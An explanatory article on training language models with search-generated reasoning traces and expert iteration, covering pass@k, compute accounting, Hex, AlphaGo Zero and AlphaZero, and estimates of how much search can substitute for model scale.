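# Training on search-generated reasoning traces: expert iteration and whether search can replace model scale

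## What is a search-generated reasoning trace, and what is claimed for it?

On a hard question, a language model usually writes out intermediate steps before answering. Those steps are called a reasoning trace. A search-generated trace comes from a procedure that tries several candidate steps or solutions and keeps one that passes a check. Developers can run such a search just to get better answers. They can also train the next version of the model on the successful traces, hoping it will find good solutions with less searching. Researchers built game-playing programs on this principle in 2017, and developers of language models have since applied it to mathematics and programming.

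### One exercise, many attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an exercise about wind pressure on a sail to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The pressure varies with the area of the sail and the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. With $P = kAV^3$, the first pair of figures gives $k = 1/256$, and the second then gives $V^3 = 2048$, so $V$ is about 12.7, although the answer key has 12.8.

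The model usually reached 2048, but its answers for the cube root varied. Of 128 attempts, eight (6.3%) ended in 12.8. A single attempt therefore nearly always fails the check, but repeated attempts eventually produce a pass.

This case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over next tokens and so over whole answers. Under this policy, "12.8" has a probability of about 0.06. Drawing many answers and comparing them is called repeated sampling, the simplest form of search. The answer key is the verifier, which judges each candidate. In other settings, the verifier may be the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, a set of software tests or another trained model. The answer key here is slightly wrong, because it rejects the better answer, 12.7 or 12.70, which 57.8% of the attempts gave. Search finds answers that the verifier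 accepts, and those answers may be incorrect.

Wang and colleagues then trained the model on this one exercise. At each step they sampled eight attempts for each of 128 copies of the exercise, then adjusted the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above their group's average more probable and the rest less so. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Distillation trains on traces more literally, by saving the accepted ones and training a model to imitate them token by token, as it would any other text. Expert iteration alternates between search and imitation over repeated rounds. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described this method with a search procedure as the expert and a neural network as the apprentice.

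Before the hundredth training step, the model was giving the accepted answer almost every time. That is only memorisation, but its scores on other problems also rose. Training on the best single exercise that Wang and colleagues found raised its score on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. Training on the sail exercise and a second one gave 74.8%. Some of this improvement has little to do with reasoning. For some exercises, the model may gain mainly by learning to present its answers in the expected format, and rewarding only varied output, with no answer key, still added 27.4 points. A good part of the improvement probably reflects ability that the model already had but did not show.

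### Counting attempts and counting operations

The standard measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For the sail exercise pass@1 is about 6%, pass@16 about 64% and pass@64 about 98%.

Averages over many problems behave less kindly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems, with software tests as the verifier. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Had every problem carried the same 28.8% chance, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The problems were very unequal, though. On one of the harder ones, which asks for a function to unscramble a string, a single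 sample passed 0.5% of the time, and at that rate even a hundred samples succeed only about 39% of the time. So pass@k has to be worked out problem by problem and averaged afterwards. (Putting a measured success rate straight into the formula above also gives a biased figure. Chen and colleagues instead drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and computed $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ samples picked from the 200 include a pass.)

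A high pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to tell which answer is right. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to choose among a hundred samples. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so the gain over a single sample was about a sixth as large.

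Search costs computation, and two approximations from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, cover most of the accounting. To process one token, a model with $N$ parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much again, for a total of $6N$. With $D$ training tokens and $T$ generated tokens,

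$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2NT,$$

where $T$ counts every token of every attempt, including the failures. The estimates leave out the work of attending to earlier text. That work is minor for short passages and grows with length, so $2NT$ understates the cost of very long traces.

A smaller model can make more attempts with the same amount of compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) set one budget at 140 billion operations per token, which is enough for one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters or seventy passes through a model with 1 billion. Whether seventy attempts by the smaller model beat one by the larger model depends on the task and the verifier.

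The same formulas show how compute divides between search and training when the aim is to produce training data. Generating a token takes $2N$ FLOPs and training on it takes $6N$. If one attempt in sixteen passes and all attempts are about equally long, search uses $32N$ FLOPs for every token kept, and training on that token adds only $6N$. If one attempt in two hundred passes, search uses $400N$, so on hard problems it accounts for nearly all the compute.

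### Gwern's argument

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each question. The effect of thinking time drew much of the attention because it meant that a customer could pay more for a better answer.

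The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thought that this missed a major point. In a forum comment quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) on 16 January 2025, Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 is "not to deploy it ...". Whenever o1 eventually reaches the right answer, someone can cut the dead ends from the transcript and use the rest to train its successor, o3.

Gwern argued that such data is worth having because even a fairly short search can make a network perform as well as one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. Gwern took this claim from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whose comparison goes back to poker programs. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview with Brown, one unit of extra inference is equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. On that view, a developer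 can train today on output comparable to that of a model it cannot yet afford to build.

Training is useful because searching harder gives a quick improvement that then levels off. Computers could examine more chess positions per second than a grandmaster decades before they played better than one, because most of the positions they examined were not worth examining. Past a certain point, improving further requires better judgement about where to search, and the results of the search can be used to train that judgement. Gwern expected the big data centres to spend most of their computation on search, which is broadly consistent with the arithmetic above, and to produce a strong model that people mostly use with little search, plus smaller and cheaper copies. Outsiders might never see the models in between.

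Gwern had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's methods. He inferred the argument from the quick succession of models, the public optimism of OpenAI's staff and the history of game-playing programs, and presented it as an attempt to work out what people at the company believed. In the same comment, he acknowledged that o1-style training might raise benchmark scores only once, after which progress would return to its usual pace. Later in the discussion, he also doubted that the gains would extend far beyond subjects where answers can be checked reliably. Another participant repeatedly asked where the answers would come from, since a game of Go ends in a win or a loss but an unsolved problem has no known answer.

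### Three claims that can fail separately

A month later *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, described the same cycle of amplifying a model with search, distilling the result into a new model, and repeating. Forethought considered this a plausible route to rapid progress, but said that the cycle might plateau quickly or that each new model might need many more parameters to absorb what the last search had found.

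To replace model scale, search has to raise performance as much as a larger model would. The exchange rate between the two is the amount of extra inference compute needed to make up for a given cut in training compute at equal performance. Forethought estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth roughly a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Among the sources it cites, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured a trade-off of this kind in the game of Hex. A rate that is favourable over the first few doublings of inference compute may not stay favourable over a thousandfold increase, and where no verifier can pick out the good attempts, extra inference may make up for hardly any training compute.

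Training has to retain the rise in score that search produces. If a model scores 30% alone and 70% with search, and its successor scores 50% alone after training on the traces, training has retained half of the gain. Even that much isn't guaranteed, because part of what a search achieves comes from making many attempts and discarding the bad ones, which a model that answers once can't do. In Anthony, Tian and Barber's account, the next apprentice can gain at most the gap between the current apprentice and the expert, and how much it does gain depends on how closely it approaches the expert. The sail exercise is a poor test of retention because the model kept the whole gain on a problem it had practised, and only scores on unfamiliar problems can show whether it learned anything useful.

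The loop must also be repeatable, which means that a search guided by the new model must reach solutions that a search guided by the old one did not. In the kind of training that Wang and colleagues used, a group of eight attempts that all pass or all fail contains none better than the average, so the model learns nothing from it about which answers are right. Progress therefore depends on problems that the model solves only sometimes. The two exercises on which it could hardly ever earn a reward did not produce gains of 30 points or more, while almost all the others did. Accuracy on the sail exercise itself had levelled off by step 100, but the next 1,440 steps of training on it, nearly one and a half million attempts, added an average of 3.4 points across six mathematics tests. The verifier checked only the answer, and by the end the model's trace for the exercise was largely unintelligible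 multilingual text with a correct calculation mixed in.

If search improves answers but training retains little of the gain, the model must search again for every question. If training retains the gain but the loop stops producing new gains after a round or two, the result is the one-time improvement that Gwern allowed for. A loop that keeps going could improve a model greatly, even if each round of search helped far less than a thousandfold increase in size would.

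### What "larger" means

Kaplan and colleagues used "scale" to mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute spent on training, taken together. In the argument about search, the word sometimes means parameters, sometimes pretraining compute and sometimes total training compute, and these can differ enormously.

A model's parameter count doesn't determine its pretraining compute (the $6ND$ spent on learning to predict ordinary text), because a small model can be trained for longer. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 1.4 trillion tokens for a model of 70 billion parameters. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes the same compute. Roberts and colleagues forecast that developers who plan to sample repeatedly should strongly favour small models trained for a long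 time, but they fitted that forecast to models of under a billion parameters on eight simple tasks.

A phrase like "a thousand times larger" can refer to pretraining compute or to parameters, and the two readings give very different results. Forethought offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the phrase refers to pretraining compute, matching the larger model takes about 19,000 times more inference. If it refers to parameters, and the training data grows in step with them, pretraining compute rises a millionfold and matching the larger model takes about 370 million times more inference. The rule isn't reliable over such large ranges, but two people who agree on every measurement could still disagree this much about what a search is worth because they define "larger" differently.

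Total training compute includes pretraining and everything after it, such as reinforcement learning and the attempts generated for it. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for everything afterwards, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold at equal performance. It also estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less total compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI leaves open whether the total for a small model should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. Including it can increase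 the total many times over for a model trained on search-generated traces.

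## How does expert iteration work in board games?

Expert iteration first produced strong results in board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a program to play Hex on a 9 by 9 board without giving it any knowledge of strategy. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect east and west. A finished chain blocks the other player, so every game has exactly one winner.

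### One round of the loop

The apprentice network takes a position and gives a probability for each move in a single pass. The expert, a tree search, examines thousands of continuations before it settles on a move. The algorithm starts with some initial apprentice $\hat\pi_0$ and builds a first expert $\pi^*_0$ from it. Round $i$ then goes as follows:

1. The apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays games against itself, and the program collects a set of positions $S_i$ from them.
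2. The expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches from each position $s$ in the set, and the program stores the position together with the result of the search.
3. A new apprentice $\hat\pi_i$ learns to predict the stored results from the positions alone.
4. The program puts the new apprentice inside the tree search, which gives a new expert $\pi^*_i$.

The apprentice supplies the positions because it picks moves much faster than the search does, and because its games lead to the sort of position it will face when it plays. Step 2 takes most of the running time, but the searches are independent and each result fits in under a kilobyte, so many computers can share the work.

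Starting a new dataset every round wastes the results of earlier searches. Anthony, Tian and Barber also tried an online version, which keeps those results and retrains after about every 24,300 new moves instead of every 243,000. This version did substantially better because the expert could use the improved apprentice sooner.

### From a search to a training example

The expert in Hex is a Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many games. It stores a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Each simulation starts at the root and uses a formula to choose moves down the tree. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and finishes the game with random moves. The search then uses the result to update the statistics of every move along the path. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

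The usual formula for choosing moves inside the tree has the name UCT, for "upper confidence bounds for trees":

$$\text{UCT}_a = \frac{r_a}{n_a} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits to the position, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried move $a$ there, and $r_a$ is the sum of the results from those tries. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves with few visits, so the search doesn't abandon a move just because its first few random games went badly. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.25 in the plain Hex search.

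Take an invented position with three legal moves after 1,000 simulations, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Move | Visits | Wins | Average result | Exploration term | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 420 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
| B | 250 | 145 | 0.580 | 0.042 | 0.622 |
| C | 50 | 26 | 0.520 | 0.093 | 0.613 |

The next simulation would try A. The scores are nearly level because each visit to the leading move shrinks its exploration term, so the other moves catch up. The visit counts differ much more, as A has received almost three times as many visits as B despite leading it by only two percentage points.

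Dividing the counts by 1,000 gives a training example, namely this position paired with the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Anthony, Tian and Barber call this a tree-policy target. A simpler option, the chosen-action target, records only that the search picked A, which amounts to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. Training then minimises one of two losses, where $a^*$ is the move with the most visits:

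$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen}} = -\log \pi(a^*|s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tree}} = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\log \pi(a|s)$$

Suppose one network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A is the best move, but the first network favours B, which is nearly as good, and the second favours C, which is clearly worse. The chosen-action loss is 1.20 for both networks because it depends only on the probability of A. The tree-policy loss is 1.09 for the first and 1.44 for the second, so it penalises the worse mistake more heavily.

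Expert iteration gives another reason to keep the full distribution, because the next search will use the network's probabilities for every move, including those the current expert rejected. If training drives B's probability towards zero, the next search will spend little time on B, even though it might be the best move.

One comparison in Hex used 100,000 searched positions to train one network on the search's chosen actions and another on its full visit distributions. The two had similar error rates when predicting the search's choice, at 47.0% and 47.7% respectively. But the network trained on full distributions was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. Elo is a rating scale on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games. This modest gain requires almost no extra computation, because the search produces the visit counts anyway.

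Three more batches of 100,000 positions added another 120 Elo. The apprentice then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, although it chose each move in a single pass and the search used 10,000 simulations. This 53.7% win rate is too close to even to show that the apprentice was better, but it had at least roughly caught up. The search was fairly weak, since it finished each simulation with random moves and had no network to guide it.

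### The network back inside the search

To build the stronger expert, Anthony, Tian and Barber added a bonus to the formula:

$$\text{score}_a = \text{UCT}_a + \frac{w\,\hat\pi(a|s)}{1+n_a}$$

The weight $w$ was 100. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.3, the bonus is 30 before the first visit, 0.3 after 99 visits and 0.01 after 2,999. Average results lie between 0 and 1, so the network's probabilities largely determine which moves the search tries first, and the results of the simulated games matter more as visits increase. The search can therefore correct the network's mistakes.

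The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search with the same number of simulations, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra time. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56% of its games against the original version, a lead of about 40 Elo points. For roughly the same extra time, better guidance improved play much more than additional simulations did.

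This network had learned only from the plain search, and by itself it played about as well as that search. The guided search could still be far stronger because it applies the network throughout the tree. The plain search had to work out from random games which replies, and which answers to those replies, were sensible. The network gives a quick estimate at each position, based on what it learned from hundreds of thousands of other positions.

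Anthony, Tian and Barber then compared the loop with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no search and makes moves more probable after wins. Both methods started from the same network. Over five training runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily from round to round. Training on the search's moves also made the network less likely to learn tricks that work only against its current opponent, because the search explores several possible replies.

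In a longer run, the network had a second output that estimated the probability of winning, and the search generated about 7.4 million more expert moves. The improved search led to a stronger apprentice, and later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the search-based experts from earlier in training.

The finished program then played MoHex, a line of Hex programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-written theorem prover to rule out bad moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new program won 75.3% of games when MoHex had the same number and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. It also won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the new program took. However, these games were against MoHex 1.0, and version 2.0 is about 250 Elo stronger on an 11 by 11 board. In *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara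 and colleagues, 2019), another program trained by expert iteration beat MoHex 2.0 on a 9 by 9 board.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently and applied it to Go, with about 100,000 times as much computation in training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, whose network starts with random parameters. It has two outputs for each position $s$: a vector of move probabilities $\mathbf p$, and a value $v$ that estimates the final result, with $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. The search uses $v$ to judge new positions in the tree, so it no longer plays random games to the end. It chooses the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the average value found below the move and

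$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the move's visit count. Unlike the bonus in Hex, a move's $U$ grows as the search visits other moves. But a move with a probability of zero would never get a bonus, so during self-play AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root, with a weight of 25%. The Hex program doesn't need this, because its ordinary exploration term ensures that every move at the root is tried at least once.

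After a game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the tree-policy loss again, with $\boldsymbol\pi$ for the search's probabilities, and the last term discourages large parameters. The first term trains the network to predict who wins. In the invented position, move A wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to an expected result of $+0.2$. If the player goes on to win, even the correct prediction, $v = 0.2$, has a squared error of 0.64. A single game is therefore a noisy training signal, and the network needs many of them. The Hex program used the apprentice's quick games for this training, because it would have needed more than 100,000 games by the expert, which would have taken more computation than Anthony, Tian and Barber had available.

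AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Each training example therefore took up to 1,600 passes through the network, so search accounts for most of the compute unless training reuses each position hundreds of times.

After those three days, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. In Go, search-generated data was therefore better training material than a large record of skilled human play. A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, trained on 29 million games over 40 days. It beat AlphaGo Master, which used the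 same algorithm but began with human data, 89 games to 11. This suggests that more training could still improve play after three days, though some of the gain probably came from the larger network.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) simplified the method and extended it from Go to chess and shogi. The team trained a separate copy of their program, AlphaZero, for each game, with 800 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero had replaced the network that generated its games only when a new network won more than 55% of a 400-game match against it. AlphaZero dropped this check and always generated games with the latest parameters. It also did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to get eight training examples from each position.

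AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips and trained its networks on 64 second-generation ones. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. It also beat Elmo, the leading shogi program, by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong across such games.

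The three programs differ in which positions they keep. Anthony, Tian and Barber kept one position from each game, because positions from the same game resemble one another, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero kept them all. *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways of changing the mix of positions, including giving long and short games equal weight, in fourteen board games. Some games showed large improvements early in training, but the average improvement was minor. Expert iteration therefore seems fairly insensitive to how positions are chosen or weighted.

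### Approximate policy iteration

The loop is a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected result from position $s$ if play follows the policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected result of playing $a$ first and following $\pi$ after that. Evaluation estimates these values. Improvement then moves to the policy

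$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

In a fixed single-player environment with finitely many positions, if the values are exact, $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ from every position, and repeating the two steps leads to an optimal policy. The method also has versions for two-player games.

Chess has about $10^{47}$ possible positions by the count in *Learning to Play*, and shogi has $10^{71}$, which is too many to compute an exact value for each. The network has to generalise from the positions it has trained on, and it reproduces the search's choices only roughly, so the guarantee no longer holds. A new network could be worse than the old one, so AlphaGo Zero checked each candidate in a match. AlphaZero improved without this check, and Anthony, Tian and Barber found that they didn't need it in Hex. These results are encouraging, but they come from particular games and don't prove that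 the loop always improves.

Tree search also improves the policy more than the one-move formula does, because it looks several moves ahead and improves the choices along the way. To measure how much search quality matters, Anthony and colleagues compared Monte Carlo tree search with two alternatives on 9 by 9 and 13 by 13 Hex boards. Plain Monte Carlo search keeps the policy for later moves fixed while it simulates, whereas policy gradient search adjusts part of the network during the search. With the same network guiding each search, tree search was on average about 20 Elo stronger than policy gradient search, which was about 65 Elo stronger than plain search. When each served as the expert for a whole training run, these differences compounded, and the resulting networks differed significantly in strength.

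The benefit of searching shrank as training went on. In the run that used policy gradient search on the 9 by 9 board, the search was 466 Elo stronger than the network alone at epoch 10, 198 at epoch 230 and 166 at epoch 450. Some of this may come from the rating method, since many of the opening moves used in the matches favour one side, and strong players may reliably turn that advantage into wins. But the gap should also shrink as the network learns what the search can find. If the two ever agree everywhere, training will no longer change the network, even though its play may still be imperfect, because a search with a limited number of simulations can miss the same things as the network.

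### What games supply

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had a perfect model of Go. Its search could repeatedly try a move, compute the exact position that followed and take the move back. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that they built in the rules and legal moves, the scoring method, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. Exact rules let a search look far ahead without accumulating errors about what a move does.

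A finished game also has a definite result. In Hex, one player must connect, so there is always a winner. The usual human ways of scoring Go aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which can score any final position. AlphaZero counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws. With conventions like these, the verifier's result is always correct under the rules it applies, whereas grading the sail exercise by its answer key meant rejecting the better answer.

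Self-play, unlike a fixed set of exercises, provides as many new games as the developer can pay for, and their difficulty rises with the player's strength. Every decisive game between two copies of the same player produces one win and one loss, however strong the player is. This advantage is weaker in chess, where draws are frequent. Each round may improve the player only slightly, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) say of their program in *AlphaGo Zero*, but the better player then generates better games for the next round. Expert iteration does not require two players, but a single-player problem needs another source of suitably difficult tasks.

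### Amplification and distillation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar idea in a different way. In *Capability amplification*, a post from October 2016, he asked how to turn a weak policy into a better one by calling it many times. His example is a system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

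The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano described it in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* as a demonstration of this approach. Tree search amplifies the network by calling it many times, and training distils the result into a network that can choose a good move without searching. His proposal replaces tree search with other ways of thinking longer, such as splitting a question into parts. He hoped to train powerful systems this way without writing a reward function that captures what people care about.

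In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) developed the proposal into iterated amplification, which they call closely related to expert iteration but without an external reward function. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification tries to build one up from small tasks that people can handle. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post pointed out that a simulated game of Go produces a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a system that consults copies of itself about an open-ended question gets no such signal.

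## How large a network can search replace in games?

Games let developers measure how much training a search can replace, because they can run the same trained network with more or less search and compare the results. In the main measurement, which comes from Hex, adding search replaces a moderate amount of training. The claim that a short search can match a model thousands of times bigger is based on a much larger figure from poker.

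### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and calculated their Elo ratings from about 700 million matches between them. An Elo of zero means perfect play, which MoHex can achieve on boards up to 9 by 9.

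Ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo until play became perfect, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that a Hex player might likewise have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

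All those ratings came from tree searches of 64 nodes, the same size as in training. Jones then took some of the 9 by 9 snapshots and varied the search from 1 node to 512. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off at the ends. The results also show which combinations of training and search are equally strong. For every tenfold cut in training compute, a player needed about 15 times as much inference compute. With $C$ for training compute and $I$ for inference compute per move,

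$$\frac{I_{\text{less trained}}}{I_{\text{more trained}}} = 15^{\log_{10}(C_{\text{more}}/C_{\text{less}})} \approx \left(\frac{C_{\text{more}}}{C_{\text{less}}}\right)^{1.18}.$$

By this formula, making up for a hundredfold gap in training takes 225 times more search, and a thousandfold gap takes about 3,400 times more. Both figures are calculated from the published rate, and the second goes well beyond what Jones tested. Going from 1 node to 512 would make up for only about a 200-fold training gap, assuming the network stays the same size and the rate holds throughout. The rate probably doesn't hold at the ends, where the curves flatten.

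Conversely, ten times more search has the same effect as about seven times more training, which is within Forethought's range of three to ten times.

### One position or all of them

Jones had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise.

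Training takes far more computation than searching for a single move. On the 9 by 9 board, a network that takes about 500,000 operations per evaluation was large enough for perfect play. Suppose a developer trains it with $10^{15}$ operations instead of $10^{16}$ and compensates by searching 512 nodes per move instead of 34. The shorter training saves $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations. If each node takes one evaluation, the larger search adds $2.4 \times 10^8$ operations per move, so it would take about 38 million moves to use up the saving. A player makes at most 41 moves in a game on this board, so this is more than 900,000 games.

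The result is very different if the search is used to produce training data. The longest runs on the 9 by 9 board used about 2 billion positions. Searching 512 nodes instead of 34 for each position would take nearly $5 \times 10^{17}$ extra operations, over fifty times as many as the shorter training saved.

### Other board games

The rate of 15 comes from one board size of one game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cited only Jones for the trade-off between training and inference when it summarised research on how AlphaZero scales. But later studies give some idea of how well the rate might apply to other games.

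Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quadrants. They found that a player's expected score depends on the ratio of the two players' training compute:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.55 in both games, whereas the Hex data imply about 1.3. A player with twice its opponent's compute should therefore score about 59% in Connect Four and 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ, but they suggest the cause could be the games themselves or the design of the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while they varied only width.

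The exchange rate between training and search depends on how much Elo each adds. In Hex, ten times more training adds 500 Elo, and 15 times more search makes up for a tenfold cut in training, so ten times more search adds about 425 Elo. In Connect Four, ten times more training adds only 220 Elo. If search added as much there as in Hex, 3.3 times more search would make up for a tenfold cut in training. But search may well add less in Connect Four too, in which case the rate would be higher than 3.3.

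Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size in their games grew roughly as the 0.62 power of training compute, so a player with 200 times more training compute should have a network about 27 times larger. However, a smaller network uses less compute at each node, so a 512-node search uses less inference compute than the earlier calculation assumed. Allowing for this, a 512-node search makes up for about a 32-fold cut in training compute and replaces a network about nine times larger. This estimate is rough because it combines a trade-off from Hex with a rule from two other games.

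In some games, more search soon stops helping much. In *AlphaDDA* (2021), the ratings of trained AlphaZero players did not change significantly beyond about 40 simulations per move in Connect Four and 200 in Othello. *AlphaViT* (2024) tested plain tree search in Connect Four and found large gains up to 1,600 simulations, but increasing to 6,400 added only about 30 Elo. Computers can play Connect Four perfectly, so a good network may leave the search few mistakes to correct.

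*AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) trained Othello agents without tree search and gave them 10,000 search iterations per move when they played. Adding 100 iterations per move during training took 30 times as much computing time and helped only slightly, apparently because search during play already provided most of the benefit.

In *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), by contrast, too little search during training limited how strong a large network became, because the weak searches gave it poor moves to learn from. For a fixed training budget, combining a large network at 100 simulations per move with a small one at 800 worked best, producing a large network 226 to 252 Elo stronger than the best one trained alone.

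### The 100,000-fold claim from poker

Noam Brown built poker programs as a doctoral student, when research teams competed mainly on scale. On the podcast No Priors, Brown explained that a player can have about 2.5 billion different hands in the last round of Texas hold'em, too many to compute a strategy for each. The programs therefore grouped similar hands into buckets and played every hand in a bucket the same way. Brown compares the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network. His team went from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000, but its program still lost clearly to four professionals over 80,000 hands.

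The professionals stopped to think about difficult decisions, whereas the program acted instantly. Brown calculated that searching during play would help as much as scaling up the model and its training by 100,000 times. Three years of earlier work had scaled them up by about 100 times. In a later talk reported by VentureBeat, Brown gave the program's thinking time as 20 seconds.

In the Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown credits the comparison to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). That paper's method starts with a blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game. When play reaches a later stage, the program solves the rest of the hand again in finer detail.

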